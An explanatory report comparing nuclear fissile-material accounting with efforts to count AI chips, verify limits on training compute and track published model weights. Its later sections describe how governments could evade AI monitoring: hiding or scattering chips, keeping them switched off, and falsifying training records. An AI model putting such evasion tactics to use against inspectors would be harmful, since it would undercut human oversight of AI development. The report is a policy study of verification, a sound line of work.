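The auditors could not identify where 0.37 tonnes of the deliveries had come from, and the original documents for early shipments from Sellafield, the main production site, had been destroyed. The surviving records were not detailed enough to trace the plutonium back to the reactors, so the audit would not have revealed plutonium that never went to Aldermaston.

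| Audit | Total acquired | Discrepancy | Share of total | Equivalent in bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium, to 1994 | 111.4 t | 2.8 t missing | 2.5% | 470 |
| US plutonium, to 2009 | 111.7 t | 2.4 t missing | 2.1% | 400 |
| US enriched uranium, to 1996 | 864.4 t of uranium-235 | 3.2 t missing | 0.4% | 130 |
| British plutonium, to 1999 | 16.8 t | 0.29 t surplus | 1.7% | 48 |

The bomb figures are based on 6 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium per bomb. Modern designs need less, so the true numbers could be higher.

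In *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a summary published with the audit, the UK Ministry of Defence doubted that any nuclear state would ever be able to account for all its material without possibility of error. It still thought audits worthwhile as a sign of good faith. The Ministry followed with *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006), which covers a defence stock that the government had put at 21.9 tonnes in Hansard (2002).

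Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published nothing comparable.

### Measuring a reactor's graphite

An audit relies on the owner's records, which a dishonest owner can falsify. Nuclear archaeology can check those records. According to *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, the field's methods can test a declaration of past production or estimate production without one.

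Past plutonium production is easiest to reconstruct for graphite reactors. Operators regularly replace the uranium fuel, but the surrounding graphite, which slows neutrons, normally stays for the reactor's whole life. Neutrons change impurities in the graphite into other isotopes, which accumulate. An inspector who measures these isotopes can estimate how many neutrons the reactor produced over its lifetime, and so how much plutonium it made.

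In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) looked for isotopes that could be used to reconstruct a reactor's past production. They had to last much longer than the reactor, be rare in nature, and not be produced in the fuel, since a leaking fuel rod could then contaminate the sample. Ten isotopes met these conditions, including carbon-14, but carbon-14 proved useless in graphite because traces of nitrogen also produce it, and the amount of nitrogen varies over the reactor's life. Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59.

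For a small change, the share of atoms converted is approximately:

f = σΦ

Here *Φ* is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and *σ* is a measure of how readily an atom captures one. For calcium-40, which becomes calcium-41, *σ* is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. If a laboratory finds that 0.41 per cent of the calcium-40 has changed, *Φ* is 0.0041 divided by *σ*, or 10²² neutrons per square centimetre. This is a realistic exposure for a graphite reactor that has run for several decades.

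The same neutrons made plutonium in the fuel. For uranium-238, *σ* is about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁴, so an exposure of 10²² would convert about 2.7 per cent of it. A position in the core that always held one tonne of uranium would have produced roughly 27 kg of plutonium, spread over many loads of fuel. In practice, analysts use a computer model of the core because fewer neutrons reach the inside of a fuel rod and faster neutrons make about a quarter of the plutonium. They repeat the measurement across the reactor and add up the results.

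Fetter expected estimates of past production to have an error of about 10 per cent. Laboratories can measure the isotopes to within a few per cent, but the reactor's design, its operating record and the computer model add uncertainty. His later figure of 5 per cent assumed complete and accurate records.

He called for a full-scale trial and expected several dozen samples to be enough. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried the method at Trawsfynydd, a civil nuclear power station in Wales, and reported its estimate in 1997. Supporters of the method now generally claim an error of a few per cent. But *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) says several hundred samples are needed per reactor. A civil power station is also an easier test than a 1950s military reactor with poor records.

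Even a perfect measurement gives only the total for one reactor. It does not show when the reactor made the plutonium or where the plutonium went, and it cannot reveal a reactor that inspectors do not know about.

### Heavy water and enriched uranium

Some military reactors use heavy water instead of graphite to slow the neutrons. Roughly a third of American plutonium came from such reactors at Savannah River. Inspectors can measure the neutron exposure of the reactors' steel parts, but the operators also used spare neutrons to make tritium. One neutron can produce one atom of either material, and a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom. A government could therefore account for the neutrons that had made 80 kg of plutonium, enough for 13 bombs, by claiming to have made one extra kilogram of tritium. It would not have to show the tritium, since most of it would have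 decayed within a few decades.

Past production is even harder to reconstruct at enrichment plants. Fetter suggested examining the depleted uranium they leave behind. A tonne of it could come from making 5.5 kg of bomb-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel, but the two processes leave slightly different amounts of a rare isotope, uranium-234. In his calculations, making reactor fuel leaves about 7.2 parts per million and making bomb-grade uranium about 6.4, a difference of some 12 per cent. But the uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent from place to place, so depleted uranium from civil production could look like the military kind because the ore came from a different mine. Inspectors would need samples of the original ore or of the enriched product.

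A cheating government might also hide the depleted uranium. Fetter wrote that concealing a tenth of American production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium, although his own ratio implies only about 20,000. Even that would be difficult, but a government that wanted to hide 250 kg of enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs, would need to hide only about 45 tonnes of depleted uranium, which would fit in five of the large cylinders that American plants use.

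*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) examines another kind of evidence, radiation damage in PTFE (Teflon), which enrichment plants use in seals. Uranium gives off alpha particles that damage the plastic, and more highly enriched uranium does more damage. By heating irradiated samples and measuring how much heat they absorbed, the researchers could detect the damage expected from producing enough uranium for one weapon. They irradiated the plastic themselves, so inspectors still need to show that the method works on old seals from a plant with a complicated history.

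Waste from plutonium separation may help reconstruct past production when the reactor no longer exists. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) uses the mixture of isotopes in the waste to work out what type of reactor the fuel came from, how long it was irradiated and when it left the reactor. The tests used simulated data. Real waste tanks often contain material from many batches, which makes them harder to interpret.

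### How the evidence disappears

These methods depend on old plants that their owners have good reasons to demolish. In 2013 contractors finished tearing down K-25, the building in Tennessee where the United States had begun enriching uranium in 1945. At Savannah River, workers have filled two reactors with grout. At Hanford, workers have sealed most of the old reactors inside protective shells with the graphite still in place, so inspectors could in principle sample it.

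Cleaning out a plant can also help, provided somebody measures the material and keeps samples before the equipment is scrapped. Workers found the 0.4 tonnes of plutonium at Rocky Flats and Hanford while emptying the buildings.

Records disappear too, along with the people who can explain them. Fetter suggested testing the paper, ink and signatures of old documents to see whether they are genuine, but a genuine document can still contain a false figure. Graphite and seals would then be the only check, and a government that expected an inspection could destroy them and pass it off as an ordinary clean-up.

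### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, each containing about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium. One small plant near Pretoria made the uranium between 1978 and 1990. The government then dismantled the bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material, but did not admit until March 1993 that it had built bombs.

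IAEA inspectors first found an apparent discrepancy in the South African plant's uranium-235. They then checked the plant's daily operating records and concluded that its possible output was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. The UK Ministry of Defence later called this accounting "crucial" to the verification, but noted that South Africa's figures contained discrepancies similar to Britain's own.

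A consistent account cannot prove that nothing is missing, but in South Africa's case the possible error was small. The country's six bombs contained about 330 kg of uranium. An error of five per cent would be 16.5 kg, less than a third of what one of those bombs needed. The government also wanted the world to believe its account, and let inspectors visit any site they asked to see, including the former weapons plants.

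North Korea had much less material, but inspectors still could not determine how much it had produced. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. The IAEA took samples from the separation plant and measured their americium-241. Plutonium slowly produces this isotope after purification, so the amount shows when it was purified. The samples indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste supposedly from the same fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) states that North Korea was hiding the extent of its earlier production. American intelligence agencies thought it might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, perhaps 10 kg, more than 100 times the declared amount.

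In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 its operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods without letting inspectors record where each had been in the reactor. Inspectors had hoped to compare the rods' exposure with their positions to find out whether they were the original fuel or had replaced an earlier load.

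The graphite remains, but the reactor has run for many years since then. If it has made another 80 kg of plutonium, a 10 per cent error in its lifetime total would be at least 8 kg, about as much as the amount originally in dispute. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States some 18,000 pages of operating records, but the talks broke down that December, partly because North Korea would not commit in writing to letting inspectors take samples.

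### How accurate the inspectors would have to be

Rearranging the threshold formula gives the largest error that inspectors could accept for a country that has produced *P*, if other states can tolerate *K* hidden bombs of *m* kilograms each:

e = Km/P

| Production | 1 hidden bomb | 10 hidden bombs | 100 hidden bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean plutonium to 1992, perhaps 10 kg | 60% | any error | any error |
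| Uranium in South Africa's bombs, 330 kg | 8% | 76% | any error |
| Soviet plutonium to the end of 1954, 1.4 t | 0.4% | 4% | 43% |
| American plutonium, 103 t | 0.006% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Soviet enriched uranium, 1,250 t | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

"Any error" means the country had not made enough material for that many bombs. The North Korean figure shows how much access matters. Even a very inaccurate estimate would have settled the question of a single bomb, so inspectors could probably have answered it with the access they had in South Africa.

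In the United States and Russia, inspectors would need an independent estimate of past production even if they had full access. The two American audits leave a gap equal to about 530 bombs in the government's own records. If inspectors used the graphite method with an error of 3 per cent at each of Hanford's nine reactors, and those errors were independent of one another, they would partly cancel and leave an error of about 1 per cent in Hanford's total. However, using the same computer model for every reactor would probably bias all nine results in the same direction.

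The Russian uncertainty is much larger. Podvig gives an uncertainty of 120 tonnes for Soviet enriched uranium, enough for about 5,000 weapons by the conversion in the 2021 study of PTFE. That is about a tenth of the world's stock of highly enriched uranium, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts at 1,240 tonnes. Russia has the largest share, about 680 tonnes in 2017 according to *Russia's use and stockpiles of highly enriched uranium pose significant nuclear risks* (2017). Even if inspectors gained full access and cut the error in the Soviet total to 1 per cent, the remaining error would be 12.5 tonnes, enough for 500 weapons.

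Fetter (1997) was more optimistic about verification overall. He argued that governments could build on the inspections they had accepted under arms treaties such as INF and START, adding tags on warheads and controls on fissile material. But the INF treaty ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, so inspectors would now start with less access than he assumed.

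### Informants and small arsenals

If accounting leaves room for hundreds of bombs, something else has to reduce the risk. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American bomb project during the Second World War, wanted treaties to make it every citizen's right and duty to report violations. The chance of exposure depends on how many people know the secret and how willing they are to talk. Suppose *n* people know about a hidden stock and each has a chance *p* of reporting it in any year. The chance that it stays secret for *t* years is:

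(1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If 20 people know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, the secret has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving ten years. If fear lowers each person's yearly chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, the secret's chance of surviving rises to about 82 per cent. So citizen reporting would work worst in the countries that most worry their neighbours. The 20 people would also not decide independently, because the government would choose them for loyalty and watch them.

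Workers sometimes reveal secret weapons programmes, but not always. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave photographs of its weapons work to a British newspaper. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. South Africa employed hundreds of people on its bombs. Foreign governments suspected the programme, but none of its workers revealed the arsenal before the president did.

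The other possibility is to reduce arsenals without eliminating them, since states that each keep a small force can tolerate a larger accounting error. If two states each keep 200 weapons and one hides another 100, it has 1.5 times as many as the other. If it hides 5,000, it has 26 times as many, and the other state's 200 weapons offer much less reassurance. The accounting error therefore limits how far states can safely reduce, and better measurements could allow deeper reductions even if they never made elimination safe.

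### A gradual loss

Stassen's "never" was too strong as a general rule, because inspectors verified South Africa's disarmament to a standard that other governments accepted. He has so far been right about the United States and Russia, unless other states would tolerate several hundred hidden bombs or had good reasons beyond the accounts to believe there were none.

But this was much less clear when he said it, because the Soviet stock was still small enough that the answer depended on inspectors' access and on how many hidden bombs other states would tolerate. No technical event in 1955 made the stock impossible for inspectors to check.

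Most of the loss came afterwards, as production grew much faster than measurement improved. At the end of 1954, all the Soviet plutonium and enriched uranium would have made about 270 bombs. The uncertainty about the enriched uranium alone is now about 18 times that amount.

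## Can the world's stock of AI chips be counted?

AI chips ought to be easier to count than plutonium. Some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, so even an honest owner can only measure a stockpile approximately. Chips are discrete objects, and the companies that sell them keep invoices. If manufacturers gave inspectors their records, the inspectors could work out total production almost exactly. Finding out where the chips are now would be much harder.

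### What outsiders can trace

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch uses it as a unit because chips vary widely in speed. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

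Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

These figures are estimates because the companies do not publish exact sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the revenue from each model by its likely price. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and those for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Epoch does not subtract chips that have worn out. An inspector with the companies' order books would not have to estimate prices, but a government could still report working chips as scrapped, much as it could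 record plutonium as waste.

Inspectors could check the order books against the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading designs, and each chip also needs specialised memory and packaging that few companies can provide. Epoch AI already compares its sales estimates with the supply of these components, as its *AI chip components documentation* explains. The 1964 American plan for inspecting enrichment plants relied on a similar comparison.

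Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Much of the world's AI computing power is in buildings that are hard to hide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world total.

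Large sites also need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that one at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. But electrical capacity alone is a poor guide to the number of chips, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents on 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million on 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a rise of about three-quarters in computing power per gigawatt.

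### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

The best-studied gap in the count is smuggling into China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or possibly a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably undermining the controls significantly. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000.

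Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the latest large estimate, combines two methods to put the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world stock and a third of China's computing power.

1. Epoch added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The result was about 530,000.
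2. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The result was about 700,000.

Both methods depend heavily on guesses. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, which implies a total of anywhere from about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. His estimate is not fully independent of the other two, because he started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch also borrowed part of the CNAS method.

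The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of the servers through a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In a smaller case, Hao Global, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 chips reached China. Most of the other allegations have not been proven in court.

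The second-largest case in Epoch's list resembles a material balance. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to a press report that Epoch quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, but it does not show where they went, and Epoch says it is possible that none reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

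C4ADS also searched public records for individual sales. It found 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the total. If Epoch's estimate is roughly right, public records show only a tiny fraction of the trade.

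The United States has lost track of smuggled chips, but the Chinese government could find many of them and declare them under a treaty. It could also leave out of its declaration chips that its companies had bought legally or made themselves. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats even its figures for known Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. The smuggling estimates are most useful for indicating how many chips a seller can lose track of while a government is trying to prevent it.

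Renting causes a different problem, because inspectors may know where a chip is but not who is using it. OpenAI relies on computing power rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips abroad without breaking American export rules, and Epoch leaves that use out of its smuggling estimate.

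### How many training runs could hidden chips support?

The formula for hidden bombs also works for hidden chips. If *S* is the world stock, *e* the share that inspectors cannot account for and *c* the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, the hidden chips could support this many runs at once:

N = eS/c

*c* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run divided by the number one chip can do in the time available. An H100 has a rated peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If it achieves half of that for 100 days, it does about 8.5 × 10²¹ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch by July 2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Repeating it in 100 days would take about 58,500 H100s.

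*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits that would apply to much smaller training runs. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for any above 10²². A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 117 H100s for 100 days. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

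The table applies both sizes of run to Epoch's range for smuggled chips.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Runs the size of Grok 4's | Runs of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5% | 5 | 2,500 |
| 660,000 | 3.3% | 11 | 5,600 |
| 1,600,000 | 8% | 27 | 13,700 |

These numbers are upper limits. Smugglers have sold chips to many buyers, often a few dozen at a time, and chips in separate buildings are harder to use for one large run. Many developers also train with 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does half as fast as 8-bit, so they would need about twice as many chips. But the owner can reuse the chips, so a government with 660,000 H100s could in principle finish 11 runs the size of Grok 4's every 100 days, or about 40 a year.

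Inspectors would have to account for all but 0.3 per cent of the world's AI chips to rule out a single hidden training run the size of Grok 4's. To rule out a single run of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for all but 0.0006 per cent, a limit ten times stricter than the one for ruling out one hidden American plutonium bomb.

But one hidden run of that size would matter far less than one hidden bomb. Developers have already exceeded 10²⁴ operations many times, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that number. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because they expect better methods to achieve more with the same number of operations.

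They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small owner could not break the main limit quickly. The same owner could pass the 10²² threshold for approval in about a week. Someone hiding 660,000 H100s in groups of 16 would need more than 41,000 sites.

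### Ageing chips and better algorithms

Hidden chips wear out, and Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. But the chips that still work become more useful as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations each year to train an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction per year.

Suppose a government hides 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and adds no more. A fixed number of them fail each year until none are left. The table shows how many models as capable as Grok 4 the government could train at once.

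| End of year | H100s needed per run | Runs if chips last 3 years | Runs if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 58,500 | 11 | 11 |
| 2026 | 19,500 | 23 | 28 |
| 2027 | 6,500 | 34 | 68 |
| 2028 | 2,200 | 0 | 152 |

The hidden stock becomes more useful for most of its life even as it shrinks, because better algorithms get more out of each chip. If algorithms improve threefold a year, two-thirds of the remaining chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the gain. The owner could also avoid most of the wear by keeping the chips switched off in a warehouse, where they would use no electricity that could be detected.

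This assumes the danger comes from a fixed level of capability. If other states care more about whether a cheat can overtake them, old chips soon matter less. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's level, a leading training run would need about 1.5 million H100s after two years, more than twice the hidden stock.

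### Finding the chips

A government could agree to monitor only newly made chips and leave the old ones alone, as the production cutoff proposed in the 1950s would have done with plutonium. If the stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, chips sold by the end of 2025 will make up only about 16 per cent of it by the end of 2027. Scher and colleagues reject this approach because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, which does not fall when others buy more.

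Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their draft would require governments to find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, informants and inspections of suspicious sites.

A registry would list each chip's owner and location, and inspectors could check a random sample, though this would not find chips that were never registered. If a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only 117, enough for one run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to check about 26,000 for the same chance.

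In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors would check samples, perhaps using cameras and identification marks that are hard to copy. Baker and colleagues call existing chips a "challenge", but think inspectors might still be able to work out where many of them are and who owns them.

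A chip's location could also be checked remotely. A trusted computer sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was still in the region, provided nobody had stolen the key. But a chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install the necessary software on chips they already have.

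Satellite images and visits can help find large sites. At New Carlisle's ratio, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 92 megawatts, about as much as 70,000 American homes use. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need about as much as 145 homes, and many ordinary buildings use that much. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would also have trouble finding underwater data centres, or training spread over many small clusters.

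### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors find a chip, they have to establish what its owner is using it for. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to do this.

| Check | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the programs it runs | Hackers have often defeated such features |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The best version needs redesigned equipment |
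| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work | Small runs fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

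Inspectors could also check the records of a training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose a company says a run took 100 days and keeps a copy of the unfinished model from each day. Inspectors choose 20 days at random, rerun each from the saved copy with the declared data, and see whether they get nearly the same result. If the company has falsified the records for 10 of the 100 days, the inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one. A company might still construct false records that pass the test, and researchers have not fully solved that problem. To protect the company's secrets, the inspectors would work on computers secured by both sides that could release only a small amount of information.

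Repeating a declared run does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would also need to measure the chips' total use. If power meters in a data centre with 100,000 H100s leave 1 per cent of its work in doubt, that is the work of 1,000 chips. In 100 days, 1,000 chips could do less than 2 per cent of a run the size of Grok 4's, but they could finish eight runs of 10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, not for runs as small as the draft agreement's limit.

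The technical checks were not ready in July 2025. Baker and colleagues wrote that month that, until researchers made substantial progress, they expected a determined government could get around both the features inside the chips and the devices attached to them. Most of the specific problems they listed had received little or no work. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

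Checks that rely on people reporting secret projects could start sooner. OpenAI's paper on its 2023 model GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each person on a secret project of that size had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, there would be only about a 6 per cent chance that nobody reported it that year. But AI systems are taking over more of the work, so a future project might need far fewer people.

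Even with all six checks, Baker and colleagues do not think governments could maintain a fixed limit on computing power indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues want to hold development back for longer, possibly decades, and would restrict research into better algorithms as well as chips. In late 2025 they believed their plan would still work if governments adopted it at once, partly because large secret government data centres probably did not exist yet.

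### Export law and tracking proposals

American law mainly controls chips when they are exported. The government tightened the 2022 rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them. It lifted the H20 restriction in July. Under a more recent policy, exporters of Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. These rules determine who may receive a chip, but they do not provide an inventory of where it goes afterwards. Reselling chips that the United States has restricted is not illegal in China.

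Several groups want the American government to track chips after they leave the seller. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and require approved shipping companies, tagged shipments and digital delivery records. The shipping companies would report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has campaigned for the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 that would require location checks on exported chips. Such measures would mostly help track chips sold after they took effect, and they would not cover chips that China makes itself.

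### How chips differ from plutonium

Time helps chip inspectors more than nuclear inspectors. Plutonium keeps almost indefinitely, while most chips bought in 2025 will be worn out or badly outdated by the mid-2030s. If governments controlled all new production, a hidden stock of chips would eventually lose its value, although better algorithms would make it more dangerous for the first few years. Hidden chips also do nothing without electricity, so inspectors can look for the power that a large computation uses.

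AI chips are harder to control than bombs because most of them serve customers with no interest in dangerous models. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI systems on monitored chips. They accept the risk that a government could abandon the agreement, take over those chips and start training quickly. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

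The timing of an inspection also matters more for AI chips than for bombs. Inspectors who find a hidden bomb can dismantle it, even many years after a government made it. But a training run may last only a few months, and the finished model does not need the chips that trained it. Inspectors who arrived a day after the run ended could destroy every chip in the building and would still have to find the model.

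## Published model weights that cannot be recalled

Training a model produces a file containing its weights. Many developers keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it, usually on the website Hugging Face, and anyone can then download it, change it and run it on their own machines. The industry calls published models "open-weight" and the rest "closed".

A developer that regrets publishing model weights can take down its own page, but it has no list of the people who kept copies and no way to delete them.

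### Kimi K3

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. The programmer Willison (2026) reported that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that they take up 1.56 terabytes. Someone with a one-gigabit internet connection could download them in about three and a half hours and keep them on a portable drive.

Running the model is harder than storing it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them to produce each word or part of a word. The selection keeps changing, so the computer needs fast access to all of them. The edition of the page for Dell customers lists one suitable Dell server, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of these chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes, so holding the file would take 20. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let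 people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site, slightly too few for K3.

That limit would not stop anyone from running smaller models. Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026) lists a model with 27 billion weights, compressed to 3.9 gigabytes, that runs on a laptop. Users had downloaded it 633,000 times by mid-July.

### Why nobody can count the copies

Hugging Face counts the downloads of each model and the modified versions, or derivatives, that users upload. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, takes most of its data from these counts. Hugging Face listed 5.35 million downloads for *Kimi K2.5*, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. The download count can be higher or lower than the number of copies, because a company's servers may download the file again every time they restart, and someone can give a colleague a copy on a portable drive without another download.

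Even public counts of the models derived from Alibaba's Qwen differ. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, and more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba may also be counting derivatives on other websites. Neither count can include versions that users never upload.

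Derivatives also make copies harder to recognise. A computer can calculate a digital fingerprint from a file's exact contents and search for matches, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The American chip company AMD made *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* (2026) by rounding many of a Chinese model's weights to save memory, so a search for the original file would miss it.

The material balance used in plutonium accounting does not work for model weights, because sending a file leaves a copy on the sender's computer. The number of copies can therefore grow without any new production.

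If one in a thousand downloads of Kimi K2.5 left a separate copy that still exists, there would be 5,350 copies. If each owner independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying an order to delete their copy, the chance of every copy being deleted would be 0.999⁵³⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and any surviving copy could be duplicated to replace the others.

### Access through servers, and theft

| | Closed model on the developer's servers | Stolen weights | Published weights |
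|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Known to the developer | Unknown, perhaps only one | Unknown, probably thousands |
| Who can use the model | Customers the developer accepts | The thief and anyone the thief supplies | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | No | Only on its own servers |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Only by recovering every copy | No |

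A developer that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards and shut the model down. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute.

Moonshot encountered such controls when it compared K3 with closed models on 80 of its own coding tasks, some about cybersecurity. OpenAI's cyber safeguards blocked 10 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one, and its safeguards diverted 13 more.

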